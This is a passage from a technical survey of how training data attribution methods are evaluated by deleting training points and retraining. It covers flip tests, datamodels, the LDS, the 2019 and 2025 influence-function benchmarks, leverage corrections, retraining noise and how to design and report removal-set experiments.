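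A smaller pool also makes the methods' removal sets overlap more. If two methods with unrelated rankings each delete 1,200 of the 5,000 images in a class, about 24% of the images they delete will be the same. If they deleted 1,200 from all 50,000 images, the overlap would be about 2.4%.

Methods that flip similar numbers of queries can still find very different training images. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the Bayesian paper planted 50 mislabelled images per class, each carrying a small pattern that taught the model to misclassify any image with that pattern. For new images with the pattern, InfoLoss ranked all 50 relevant training images in its top 50. Representation similarity found 98.5% of them, and IF found about 6%. TRAK found less than 1%, although it had nearly tied with InfoLoss at flipping ordinary queries.

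### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Researchers have also used the flip test to study models. *Datamodels* defined a prediction's data support as the smallest set of training points whose deletion changes that prediction. The paper guided its search for this set with a linear datamodel, which gives each training image a weight for the query. It fitted these weights to the outputs of 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10.

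The search deletes the 10 images with the largest weights, then the top 20, 40 and so on, retraining each time and recording the query's average margin. It interpolates linearly between these measurements to estimate how many deletions bring the margin to zero, then adds 20% to that number to be safe. For more than 90% of 300 random test images, models retrained without the resulting set misclassified the image.

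About half of the test images had an estimated data support of 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images. For a fifth of the test images, deleting fewer than 40 was enough to flip the prediction. When the search instead used influence scores, TracIn or similarity in a pretrained network, even the best of these methods required deleting more than 600 training images per test image to flip a fifth of the predictions.

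A set that flips a prediction puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest such set, but failing to find a small set doesn't show that the prediction is robust. The best alternative to datamodels would have made the most fragile fifth of predictions look about 15 times as robust as they were. Flip rates therefore depend on both the model and the search method, and methods can be compared fairly only on the same model and queries. Fitting the datamodels also took far more training than the alternatives needed.

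Later tests differ in how they search for the smallest set that flips a query. Bae and colleagues test six values of k, so they know only which two sizes each flip falls between. They report that Singla and colleagues instead use bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes. Narrowing a range of 0 to 1,280 points down to ten takes seven rounds of retraining. Bisection can miss the smallest set if a query flips at one size but not at a larger one.

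### Deleting from both ends of the ranking

*LoRIF* compares single deletions with group deletions. Its method, also called LoRIF, compresses stored training gradients so it can keep more detail. The paper compares this method with LoGRA, an earlier one that stores gradients without this compression.

The paper averaged the effect of each of the 50 random single deletions described earlier over 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. The 95% intervals don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of queries, not the choice of deletions.

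For the group test, the paper used the full training set of 232,585 text blocks and ten queries. For each query, it deleted either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked blocks from each method, then retrained GPT-2 with three seeds. The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. With a good method, deleting the highest-ranked blocks should raise perplexity as much as possible, and deleting the lowest-ranked blocks should lower it as much as possible.

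| Blocks deleted | Top, LoRIF | Top, LoGRA | Bottom, LoRIF | Bottom, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

At the three larger deletion sizes, LoRIF's top deletions do about 3% more damage than LoGRA's, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only when a quarter of the data is deleted. The difference between the methods is clearer for bottom deletions, where the interval excludes zero at all three sizes. Testing only top deletions would not have produced this evidence about harmful points. Neither top nor bottom deletions give a clear result for 128 blocks.

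The changes from the full model are harder to interpret than the differences between methods. In the paper, every model made the same number of passes through its training data, so a model missing a quarter of the data also trained for a quarter fewer steps. A random deletion of the same size would show how much of the change comes from this. The comparison between the two methods is fair because both lose the same number of steps.

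LoRIF outperforms LoGRA on single deletions, large group deletions and the LDS, where it scores 0.343 to LoGRA's 0.312. It is encouraging that all three tests rank the methods the same way, but the two methods are closely related, and rankings are more likely to differ between tests when the methods make different kinds of error.

### Deleting for twenty images at once

Flipped predictions don't apply to a model that generates images, so *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at whether the picture generated from the same starting noise changes after training images are deleted. Deleting random images barely changes the picture, so if it changes noticeably, the deleted images probably supported it.

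In each of six runs, Liu and colleagues generated 20 query images. Each method picked the top 2% of the training data for every query. They deleted all of a method's picks together, retrained the model once and regenerated the queries from the same noise. They then measured how similar each new picture was to the original, and did the same for a model retrained after random deletion. The score, known as AUC, is the chance that a picture from the method's model has changed more than one from the random-deletion model. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than random deletion, and 1 means every picture from its model changed more than any from the random-deletion model.

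The table gives the AUC, averaged over four similarity measures, for five of the seven methods tested. ArtBench-10 contains artworks and MS-COCO contains captioned photographs. TID is Liu and colleagues' gradient-based method, and TIDE is a much faster version trained to reproduce TID's rankings. MUCS makes the model unlearn the query and records how the loss on each training image changes. DAS compares gradients, and DINO compares the images' features in a separate network.

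| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| DINO | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |

Because 20 queries share each retrained model, testing all seven methods and a control takes only 54 training runs, including the six original models. But for any one query, usually at least 90% of the deleted images were chosen for other queries, so a change in its picture may be due to those images.

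The methods also delete different amounts of data, from 21% to 33% of the training set. Each picks 2% per query, but a method that keeps choosing the same images deletes fewer distinct ones. The random control deletes the most, although Liu and colleagues call it equally sized. Its twenty independent draws of 2% cover 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of the data. This makes random deletion harder for the methods to beat. The unequal totals also put DINO at a disadvantage to the other methods, because similarity-based methods tend to pick the same visually typical images for many queries. Deleting the same number of distinct images for every method would fix both problems.

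Liu and colleagues also tested the leverage correction, the factor 1/(1 − h), which TID leaves out, as TRAK does. TID also leaves out the training residual, the model's error on the training image. Restoring the residual alone changed the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.835 to 0.832, and restoring both gave 0.838. The standard error of TID's score is 0.027, so the test detected no benefit from either. This is weak evidence against the idea that the leverage correction improves forecasts, because a correction can affect the result of a top-k test only if it changes which points are in the top k.

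### Why the winner can have a low LDS

The LDS depends on the scores of all the training points, while a top-k test depends only on which k points score highest. If the effects of single points add up and retraining adds no noise, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true effects of random subsets equals the correlation between the scores and true effects of the individual training points.

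Suppose again that the effects of 10,000 points are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Method A scores the 100 most helpful points exactly and gives every other point a score of zero. Method B scores every point with random error, so its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the true effects.

| Method | Total effect of deleting its top 100 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| A: exact for the top 100, zero elsewhere | 267 | about 0.26 |
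| B: noisy for every point | 160 | about 0.58 |

If the query's margin is 200 in the same units, deleting the points A chooses flips the prediction and deleting the points B chooses doesn't. B's LDS is still more than twice as high, because random subsets combine thousands of small effects that A has no information about. If the effects of the other 9,900 points were only a tenth as large, A's LDS would rise above 0.9, so the two tests agree more when a query depends on only a few points.

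In Bae and colleagues' results, the best method on CIFAR-10 depended on the test. When they averaged each method's scores over ten trained models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, its deletions still flipped more predictions than any other method's.

Joint effects can also make the two tests give different results. InfoLoss chooses each point based on the points it has already removed, so it can look for points that matter together. Finding such points raises a method's score on a top-k test, but the LDS can't measure this ability.

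Zhang and colleagues object that the LDS doesn't evaluate attribution for one particular trained model, and this objection applies to flip tests too. Bae and colleagues average over new seeds, so they test whether deletions change what the training procedure usually produces. The Bayesian paper retrains from the original starting weights with the same data order, which comes closer to testing an explanation of one particular model.

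## The same methods tested on several constructions

Most deletion tests use one or two constructions, so when two papers disagree about a method, the cause may be the removal sets, the data or the models. Two benchmarks each include several constructions in one experiment. Koh and colleagues published the first in 2019 to test influence functions (IF). Rubinstein and Hopkins based the second on it in 2025 to compare IF with the rescaled influence function (RIF) and the Newton step (NS). Both use logistic regression.

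| Construction | Sets per data set, 2019 | Sets per data set, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Close in one feature | 100 | 40 |
| Clustered by all features | 100 | 40 |
| Clustered by gradient | 100 | none |
| Random within one class | 100 | none |
| Uniformly random | 100 | 40 |
| High influence | 1,200 | 160 |
| **Total** | **1,700** | **280** |

High-influence sets make up 71% of the 2019 collection and 57% of the 2025 one, while uniformly random sets make up 6% and 14%. The 2025 column is based on the assumption that each of the four influence rankings supplied one set at each of the 40 sizes.

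### The 2019 results

Koh and colleagues wanted IF's predictions to be as inaccurate as possible, so they favoured large, coherent groups with a strong effect on the model. Their sets contain 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They used cross-validation to choose the penalty on large weights separately for each data set.

| Data set | Task | Training points | Features | Penalty per point (λ/n) | Test accuracy |
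|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 0.00022 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.001 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 0.001 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Whether a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 0.0001 | 67.4% |

MNIST has only about 40 within-class sets because each of its ten classes holds about a tenth of the images, too few for the larger sets.

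Koh and colleagues retrained the model once for each set and compared the measured effects with IF's forecasts. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99 for every data set and quantity they plotted, even though many forecasts were far from the measured effect, and usually too small.

The plots for test prediction and test loss use a single query, the test point with the highest loss. Koh and colleagues state that each plot covers all the sets, including those they built for other queries. They chose 200 of the 1,200 high-influence sets for their influence on the plotted query and the other 1,000 for their influence on five other test points. Many of those 1,000 sets probably affect the plotted query too, since emails that help a model recognise one spam message tend to help it recognise others. Results for more typical test points were similar.

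The published range also rests on only ten separate rank correlations, although there are 14 plots: four for test prediction, five for test loss and five for self-loss. In a two-class model, the loss on a query depends only on its raw score and always rises as the score moves away from the correct class. IF's forecast for the loss is likewise a fixed multiple of its forecast for the score. The test-prediction and test-loss plots for the same data set and query must therefore have exactly the same rank correlation.

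The sets also overlap. Each of the largest high-influence sets contains about a quarter of the data and comes from a pool that holds 37.5% of it, so two sets from the same pool share about two-thirds of their points. A collection of 1,700 sets therefore provides less evidence than 1,700 unrelated deletions would.

### What a pooled correlation describes

Pooling removal sets from several constructions can make a method look better or worse than it does on any one of them. Each example in this table pools four sets from each of two constructions.

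| Example | First construction | Second construction | Rank correlation within each | Rank correlation together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order within a construction | Predictions 1, 2, 3, 4; effects 2, 4, 1, 3 | Predictions 11, 12, 13, 14; effects 12, 14, 11, 13 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Different scales | Predictions 1, 2, 3, 4; effects 1, 2, 3, 4 | Predictions 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5; effects 2.1, 6.3, 10.5, 14.7 | 1 | 0.57 |

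In the first example, the method cannot order the sets within either construction. It scores 0.76 on the pooled sets because it correctly predicts that every set in the second construction has a larger effect than every set in the first. In the second example, the method perfectly orders the sets within each construction, but the actual effects in the second construction are 4.2 times the predicted effects. It therefore ranks many of those sets too low when the two constructions are pooled.

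If the effects in the second example were 2.1 times the predictions instead of 4.2 times, the pooled correlation would be 0.76, the same as in the first example. A pooled score of 0.76 can therefore come from a method that orders the removal sets perfectly within every construction or from one that cannot order them within any.

The score also depends on how many sets each construction contributes. Suppose a method separates the constructions perfectly but has no information about the order within them. With many sets, its expected rank correlation is

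1 − (sum over constructions of a³)

where a is the share of the sets that a construction contributes. Two equal constructions give 0.75. If one contributes 90% of the sets and the other 10%, the same method scores only 0.27. Three equal groups give 0.89, which happens to be the bottom of the range that Koh and colleagues report.

The removal sets in their data could fall into roughly three groups. If a third of the sets raised the loss on the query, a third lowered it and a third had little effect, a method could score 0.89 by sorting the sets into those groups and guessing the order within each. Effects on self-loss are never negative, but self-loss adds up the losses on all the deleted points, and the sets differ in size by a factor of 100. A method might therefore achieve a high correlation just by counting the points in each set.

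IF almost certainly did more than distinguish large sets from small ones, though the pooled correlations alone don't show this. Koh and colleagues colour their plots by construction and observe that the points for self-loss follow a tight curve, which would be unlikely if IF could distinguish sets only by size.

A pooled score can also hide a complete failure on one construction. Suppose a method ranks all 1,700 sets correctly, except that it reverses the order of the 100 uniformly random sets. If those 100 sets are adjacent in the ranking because their effects are similarly small, the overall correlation is still 0.9996. Reversing 300 adjacent sets, the number of one-feature and clustered sets combined, would lower it only to 0.989. The 2019 correlations mostly measure how well IF ranks high-influence sets, both against each other and against the rest.

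Tests that use one construction and one set size avoid this problem. For example, Choi and colleagues tested IF on the same dog and fish images with random sets of equal size and found a median of 0.984, so differences in size or construction cannot have raised the median.

Heo and colleagues found IF correlations close to zero on groups of similar points. These groups were also all the same size within each test, but the use of neural networks and held-out loss could explain the low correlations too.

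### Cat vs Dog

Rubinstein and Hopkins kept two of the 2019 data sets and added four. For the images, sounds and film reviews, they used a pretrained network to turn each example into a list of features, and retrained only the logistic regression on those features.

| Data set | Task | Training points | Features | Features per point | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 | 83.0% |
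| Cat vs Dog | Small photographs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 80.9% |
| Truck vs Automobile | Small photographs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 92.7% |
| DogFish | Dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 | 98.3% |
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 | 96.1% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 | 87.7% |

The main comparison uses the first five. Its removal sets contain between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, compared with up to 25% in the 2019 benchmark. Rubinstein and Hopkins added up the predicted probabilities of one class, or the losses, over a mixture of high-loss and random test points, rather than measuring one query at a time. They also measured a version of self-loss over the whole training set, including the deleted points.

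On almost every data set, RIF's predictions were close to the measured effects and agreed with NS's predictions. IF's predictions were usually too small.

On Cat vs Dog, IF also ranked the sets incorrectly. Rubinstein and Hopkins plotted its forecasts of test predictions against the retraining effects, and different constructions followed very different curves, so a larger forecast did not always go with a larger effect. RIF stayed accurate on the same sets. Cat vs Dog is their main example, but they report that the correlation between IF's forecasts and the retraining effects failed in several experiments.

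This is stronger evidence against relying on IF's rankings than the 2019 counterexamples, because Cat vs Dog consists of ordinary photographs and its removal sets come from standard methods. Koh and colleagues had to design artificial data to make IF rank sets badly, and in one case they also had to search for the query and the removal sets.

It also resembles the second pooling example, in which each construction has its own scale. An experimenter who tested IF on only one construction might have found a high rank correlation and concluded that IF orders removal sets well on this data.

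### Unequal rescaling factors

Koh and colleagues left open why IF ranked their sets so well, because their theory allowed much worse results. They split IF's error into two parts: the gap between the retraining effect and NS, and the gap between NS and IF. NS was close to the retraining effect on the four data sets where they computed it, with somewhat more error on Diabetes, so most of IF's error came from its keeping the curvature of the deleted points.

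For self-loss, they prove that this second gap has a limit. Apart from a term that depends on the third derivative of the loss, NS lies between IF and

(1 + 3σ/2λ + σ²/2λ²) × IF

where λ is again the strength of the penalty and σ the largest unpenalised curvature. If σ is ten times λ, the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to about 66 times the forecast. A range that wide allows IF to rank sets very badly, but the measured effects stayed within a narrow band.

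In general, no such limit exists for a prediction on a query. Whenever IF and NS forecast parameter changes in different directions, then for any pair of score changes, some query makes the two methods predict that pair. Suppose a model has two parameters, and for some removal set IF forecasts a parameter change of (1, 0) and NS forecasts (1, 1). For a query with features (2, −7), IF predicts a change of +2 in the raw score and NS predicts −5.

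Rubinstein and Hopkins use leverage to explain why IF's rankings usually succeed but fail on Cat vs Dog. If every point had the same leverage h, IF's forecasts would all be too small by the same factor, 1/(1 − h), and their order would not change.

When leverages vary, each removal set has its own factor:

(sum over i in T of sᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)) / (sum over i in T of sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the IF score of point i. If all the scores have the same sign, this is a weighted average of the points' factors. A construction that tends to select high-leverage points therefore has a larger factor than one that selects low-leverage points, and in a plot of forecasts against effects the two follow different lines. The factor of 2.1 in the pooling example would correspond to a leverage of about 0.52 in one construction and close to zero in the other.

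The factor can even be negative when a set contains scores of both signs. For example, if one point has a score of +3 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has a score of −2 and a leverage of 0.5, IF predicts an effect of +1 for removing both, while RIF predicts 3.33 − 4 = −0.67. This is more likely with random and clustered sets than with sets from one end of an influence ranking, because they often contain positive and negative scores that nearly cancel.

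The model's confidence is one likely reason constructions differ in leverage. The leverage formula contains ŷ(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 for a point at the decision boundary but less than 0.05 for a point the model classifies with 95% confidence, so the first has over five times the leverage if the features are the same. Points that the model classifies correctly and confidently also have small gradients, so they rarely appear in high-influence sets, whereas random sets contain them in proportion to their number. An experimenter could check this explanation without retraining by comparing the average leverage of the sets from each construction.

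RIF was accurate on Cat vs Dog, so the clustered sets there seem to have been mild. If they had removed most of the curvature in some direction, RIF would have failed as IF did, as in the earlier example of 25 copies. The differences between single points probably mattered more than the similarity within groups.

However, the leverage of single points cannot explain all the 2019 results. The Diabetes data has 127 features for 20,000 points, so its average leverage is below 0.7%, and the average for CDR is at most about 1.4%. The average one-point correction is therefore tiny on both data sets, yet IF tended to underestimate effects there too. The size of the removal sets is a more likely cause, because even randomly deleting a quarter of the data makes IF's forecast about 25% too small. The high correlations on those data sets also need another explanation, and the mixture of signs and sizes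 may be part of it.

### More data or a stronger penalty

Rubinstein and Hopkins repeated the self-loss test on random IMDB subsamples of different sizes. IF and RIF made similar forecasts when there were many more reviews than features. As the number of reviews fell, IF became less accurate, while RIF mostly kept its accuracy. Average leverage is at most 1.3% with all 40,000 reviews but could reach 26% with 2,000, and leverage could also vary more between points in the smaller sample.

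*Newfluence* likewise concludes that IF is unreliable for models with many parameters relative to their training data. It proposes a more accurate approximation that takes a similar amount of computing.

A penalty on large weights adds curvature, which lowers every point's leverage just as adding data would. Suppose the data supplies 1 unit of curvature in each of two directions, and the penalty adds λ to both. Point A supplies 0.5 units in the first direction and point B supplies 0.1 in the second.

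| Penalty λ | Factor for A | Factor for B | A's factor ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

A stronger penalty brings both factors closer to 1, which corrects the scale of IF's predictions, and closer to each other, which corrects the order of the predictions.

In both benchmarks, IF was generally more accurate when the penalty was stronger. Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the penalty on Dogfish and found that IF was accurate only when the penalty was strong, while RIF was accurate throughout. Koh and colleagues repeated their experiment with several penalties on Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and a tenth of MNIST, and IF's rank correlation generally rose with the penalty for all three quantities.

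The penalty may also explain why IF's ranking failed on Cat vs Dog, which has 0.21 features per point, but did well in 2019 on Dogfish, which has 1.14. Cross-validation selected a penalty of 0.022 per training point for Dogfish, the strongest in the 2019 benchmark. Rubinstein and Hopkins kept that value but set the penalty to 0.00001 for their new data sets. If both numbers are on the same scale, the penalty on Cat vs Dog is 2,200 times weaker. Cross-validation might have selected a stronger one, and IF might then have ranked the sets better. But Truck vs Automobile has the same penalty, number of points and number of features as Cat vs Dog, so those three numbers alone do not determine how badly IF does.

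### Where RIF missed

Rubinstein and Hopkins report that RIF's predictions were visibly inaccurate on ESC-50 and on some of the subsampled versions of IMDB. RIF can be inaccurate because the deleted points share curvature, or because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The change in curvature also affects NS.

Shared curvature is a plausible cause on ESC-50, which has 50 categories of sound with about 32 training clips each. The largest removal sets contain 80 clips, so a set built around one clip could include every training clip in a category, such as all the recordings of cats, and leave little training data in the directions that distinguish that category. In Cat vs Dog, each class has thousands of images, so 480 neighbours of one photograph are less likely to include all of any natural group.

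RIF also benefits because the removal sets contain at most 5% of the training points. With few parameters per training point, RIF gives nearly the same results as IF and has the same error on random sets, which is about 5% for sets of that size but 25% for the largest sets in the 2019 benchmark. RIF's good results may therefore not hold for sets as large as those, and it would need to be tested on them.

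For least squares with random, normally distributed features and more points than features, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that RIF stays close to NS as long as the number of deleted points is well below n/√d, where n is the number of training points and d the number of features. For a data set the size of Cat vs Dog, n/√d is about 210. RIF remained accurate on Cat vs Dog for sets of up to 480 points, but the estimate ignores constant factors, so it doesn't determine exactly where RIF should begin to fail.

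RIF's advantage is clearest when only one point is deleted, because its forecast then matches that of NS. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image from Truck vs Automobile, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training data. They then forecast how removing it would change the model's raw score for that image. RIF came much closer to the measured change than IF, which tended to understate it. If such a planted image has a leverage of 0.5, IF captures only about half of its effect, so someone searching for poisoned data by IF score could overlook it.

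## Building and reporting a collection of removal sets

An experimenter can plan for most of the problems described so far before retraining any models. The steps below show how, with a reason for each.

1. Write down which deletions the method will have to forecast in practice. A company that lets people withdraw their data needs forecasts for one contributor's records, and a test on random halves of the data doesn't measure those.
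2. Choose constructions that resemble these deletions. If the data has real groups, such as contributors, delete those, and otherwise build clusters. Add uniformly random sets too, because they don't depend on a choice of features, distance or score, and because most other papers report them.
3. Fix a few set sizes and use them for every construction. Otherwise an apparent difference between constructions may be a difference in size.
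4. Build and save the sets before computing the scores under test. This avoids selection bias, and it stops anyone from adjusting the sets after seeing the results. If a construction needs a score, use a neutral one.
5. Give every method the same sets, so that only the forecasts differ and the methods share the cost of retraining.
6. For each clustered or high-influence set, draw a control set that has the same number of points from each class.
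7. Train the full model with about 20 random seeds to see how much its outputs vary, then decide how many seeds each removal set needs.
8. Report each construction separately, with a rank correlation and a slope.

### Size and class balance

A method that only counts the deleted points can reach a pooled rank correlation of 0.96 across 20 sets at each of five sizes, according to the earlier formula for pooled constructions. Computing the correlation within each size and averaging the five results removes this advantage.

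The experimenter can't fix the sizes of real groups, so it helps to report how well size alone ranks them. An attribution method is informative only if it ranks the groups better than size does.

A removal set's effect can also come entirely from the change in class balance. In Koh and colleagues' disease task, each labelling function gives only one label. They found that each function's sentences helped the model on test examples with the same label and hurt it on examples with the other label. They measured the two groups separately because adding them together would have hidden these opposite effects. A function's label alone was enough to predict the direction of its effects. To test whether the particular sentences mattered, an experimenter could delete the same number of random sentences with the same label.

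Controls also allow a stricter test, in which the experimenter subtracts the effect of deleting each control from the effect of deleting its cluster, and correlates the measured differences with the forecast ones. Suppose deleting a cluster of 1,000 dog photographs lowers a query's log-odds of "dog" by 0.35, and deleting 1,000 random dog photographs lowers the log-odds by 0.22. The similarity of the photographs in the cluster then accounts for only 0.13. A method that predicts only the shift in class balance forecasts a difference of zero for every pair, so it gets no credit on this test. However, each difference contains the noise from two removal sets, which doubles the noise variance.

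### Sets that share points

The 5% of training points nearest a photograph include the nearest 1%, so removal sets of different sizes around the same photograph overlap. Building five sizes around each of 20 photographs gives 100 sets but only 20 independent choices. If a method makes nearly the same error at every size around a photograph, a confidence interval that treats the 100 sets as independent will be too narrow by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

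Bae and colleagues compute their intervals with a bootstrap. They repeatedly resample the existing subsets with replacement and recalculate the score to see how much it varies. Resampling whole sets works for uniformly random sets because each one is an independent draw, even though two sets may share points. For clusters, the bootstrap should resample centres and keep all the sets around a centre together, along with their controls. For high-influence sets, it should resample queries, because sets built for the same query come from the same few points. Drawing a new centre for every cluster makes better use of the retraining budget, because the sets are then independent.

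### How noise limits the correlation

The earlier formula for a perfect method's correlation covers one retraining per set. To extend it to several seeds, let t be the true average effect of deleting a removal set, and let s² be its variance across sets. If the noise in one retraining has variance σ², the average over R seeds is

y = t + e

where e has variance σ²/R and is unrelated to t. Suppose a method forecasts t perfectly. The covariance between its forecasts and the measured effects is s², because the noise contributes nothing on average. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

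s² / (s × √(s² + σ²/R)) = √(1 − q)

Here q is the share of the variance in the measured effects that comes from noise. If noise makes up half of the variance, even a perfect method has an expected correlation of only 0.71, and if it makes up 90%, the limit is 0.32. An imperfect method's correlation shrinks by the same factor, provided its errors are unrelated to the noise. The limit for Spearman's correlation is similar, because the two coefficients differ by at most about 0.02 in the 220 settings that *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* compares.

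The same paper measured the noise with half of the training data removed. For a typical query, the ratio σ²/s² was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles), and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI (where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question). The top row of this table follows from those ratios. The other rows are calculated by assuming that the effects of single points add up and that the noise is the same at every removal size.

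| Share of data in each random set | Limit with three seeds, CIFAR-10 | WikiText-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The limit is higher for clusters, because their effects vary more. With the pairwise correlation of 0.1 used earlier, it rises from 0.18 to 0.80 for deleting 1% of CIFAR-10. An experimenter has to estimate the noise share for each construction to compare them fairly.

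This arithmetic also changes how to interpret the poor results many papers report for deleting single points. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that such tests are "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example barely changes the distribution of models that training can produce, so detecting the change takes many runs. They find that common attribution methods can approximate that distribution well even when the correlation is low.

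### Choosing the number of seeds

Park and colleagues trained five models on each subset. Bae and colleagues trained as many as they could: 100 for small regression networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and five for language tasks. They found that scores for TRAK, influence functions (IF) and SOURCE rose with more seeds, as expected from the formula. At the noise ratios above, the highest possible correlation is 0.92 with 20 seeds on CIFAR-10, 0.96 with five on WikiText-2 and 0.98 with five on QNLI. Five seeds may therefore be enough for the language tasks, at least when half of the data is removed.

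It takes fewer seeds to measure the noise and correct for it than to average it away. The correction in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* works like this:

1. For each removal set, compute the variance of the output across its R seeds.
2. Average these variances over all the sets to estimate σ².
3. Subtract σ²/R from the variance of the averaged effects, which leaves an estimate of s².
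4. Compute the Pearson correlation with s in place of the standard deviation of the measured effects.

The correction requires at least two seeds per set. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds came closer to the noise-free score than plain averaging over 20 seeds could with any number of subsets.

For a fixed number of training runs, using more seeds per removal set means using fewer sets. The paper proves an upper bound on the error of the corrected score, and a short calculation shows that the bound is lowest when the number of seeds per set, R, equals the noise ratio σ²/s². This suggests three or four seeds for random halves of CIFAR-10, about 18 for random sets with 5% of CIFAR-10, and two, the minimum, for the language tasks. These numbers are only a guide, because the R that minimizes the bound may not minimize the actual error.

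Using the same seeds for every removal set can remove some of the noise without extra training runs. Some starting weights may raise the output for a query regardless of which points are removed. If every set uses seeds 1, 2 and 3, this shifts all the measured effects equally and doesn't change the correlation. If such shifts made up half of the noise variance on CIFAR-10, sharing three seeds would raise the limit for random halves from 0.68 to 0.80. The gain is probably smaller for large deletions, because they change the batches and therefore the course of training. The noise estimate should also exclude the shared shifts, which the experimenter can do by subtracting each seed's average over all sets before step 1. A bootstrap over sets won't show how much the result depends on the three seeds chosen.

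Another option is to fix the seed and study one specific model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) hold the starting weights and data order constant and ask how that model would have turned out with different data. Each removal set then has exactly one correct answer, so there is no retraining noise. Their method, also called MAGIC, computes the influence function by differentiating through the whole training run. When they deleted random sets of 1% of CIFAR-10, its rank correlation was 0.96, above the limit of 0.18 calculated earlier for three unpaired seeds. The best existing methods reached 0.25.

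Even with a fixed seed, a tiny change in the weight of one example can have an erratic effect on the final model in some training procedures, so a repeatable result may still be impossible to forecast. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore use training procedures that respond smoothly to such changes. Their test is also more demanding than one that averages over seeds, because a method could forecast the average effect correctly but miss what is specific to one run. This is the right test for someone investigating a deployed model, but the average matters more to someone deciding whether to buy a data set for future models.

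Comparing only averages can also miss an effect. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting one training point changed the average prediction most, while deleting another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also used influence functions to pick handwritten digits whose removal should reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed that it did. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) would miss such effects because it compares averages, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that compare variances or whole distributions, which need many more seeds. With normally distributed noise, a variance estimated from three runs has a standard error as large as the variance, and with 20 runs the standard error is still about a third of the variance.

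### Reporting the results

For each construction, a report should give the number of sets and seeds, the rank correlation within each size, the highest correlation that noise allows, and the slope. The slope is worth including because forecasts can have the wrong scale. In their tests, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the forecasts from TRAK and from EK-FAC, a fast approximation to influence functions, to fit them on the same plot as the true losses, because the forecasts were so far from the right order of magnitude.

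To find the slope, an experimenter should fit a line that predicts the retraining effects from the forecasts. Noise in the retraining effects then adds scatter but doesn't change the expected slope, which is 1 for a perfect method and 2 for a method that halves every effect. Predicting the forecasts from the retraining effects instead gives a perfect method a slope of 1 − q, where q is the share of the variance in the retraining effects that comes from noise. If noise supplied half of the variance, a perfect method would seem to halve every effect.

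Random errors in the forecasts lower the slope and can hide a method's tendency to understate effects, as in the earlier example of sets selected by IF score. Also reporting the average error makes this tendency easier to notice. The experimenter subtracts the full model's output from every retrained output, so an error in the full model's output shifts every measured effect by the same amount. This changes the average error but not the slope or correlation, so the full model's output should be averaged over several seeds too.

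Small collections also make Spearman's correlation slightly too low on average. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the expected error for M sets as

3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is the Spearman correlation over all possible sets and τ is Kendall's correlation, which compares the numbers of pairs in the right and wrong order. For normally distributed data with ρ = 0.58, τ is 0.41, so a test with 20 sets would give 0.56 on average. Averaging over queries doesn't remove this error. It matters little when every construction has the same number of sets, but it can distort a comparison between 20 sets of one kind and several hundred of another. Replacing the measured Spearman correlation r with

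((M + 1)r − 3k) / (M − 2)

where k is the measured Kendall correlation, removes the bias.

### A budget of 1,200 retrainings

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well several methods forecast the withdrawal of one contributor's photographs from a data set like CIFAR-10, and can afford 1,200 training runs on top of those for the full model. The data doesn't record who contributed what. One reasonable plan is

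4 constructions × 5 sizes × 20 sets × 3 seeds = 1,200

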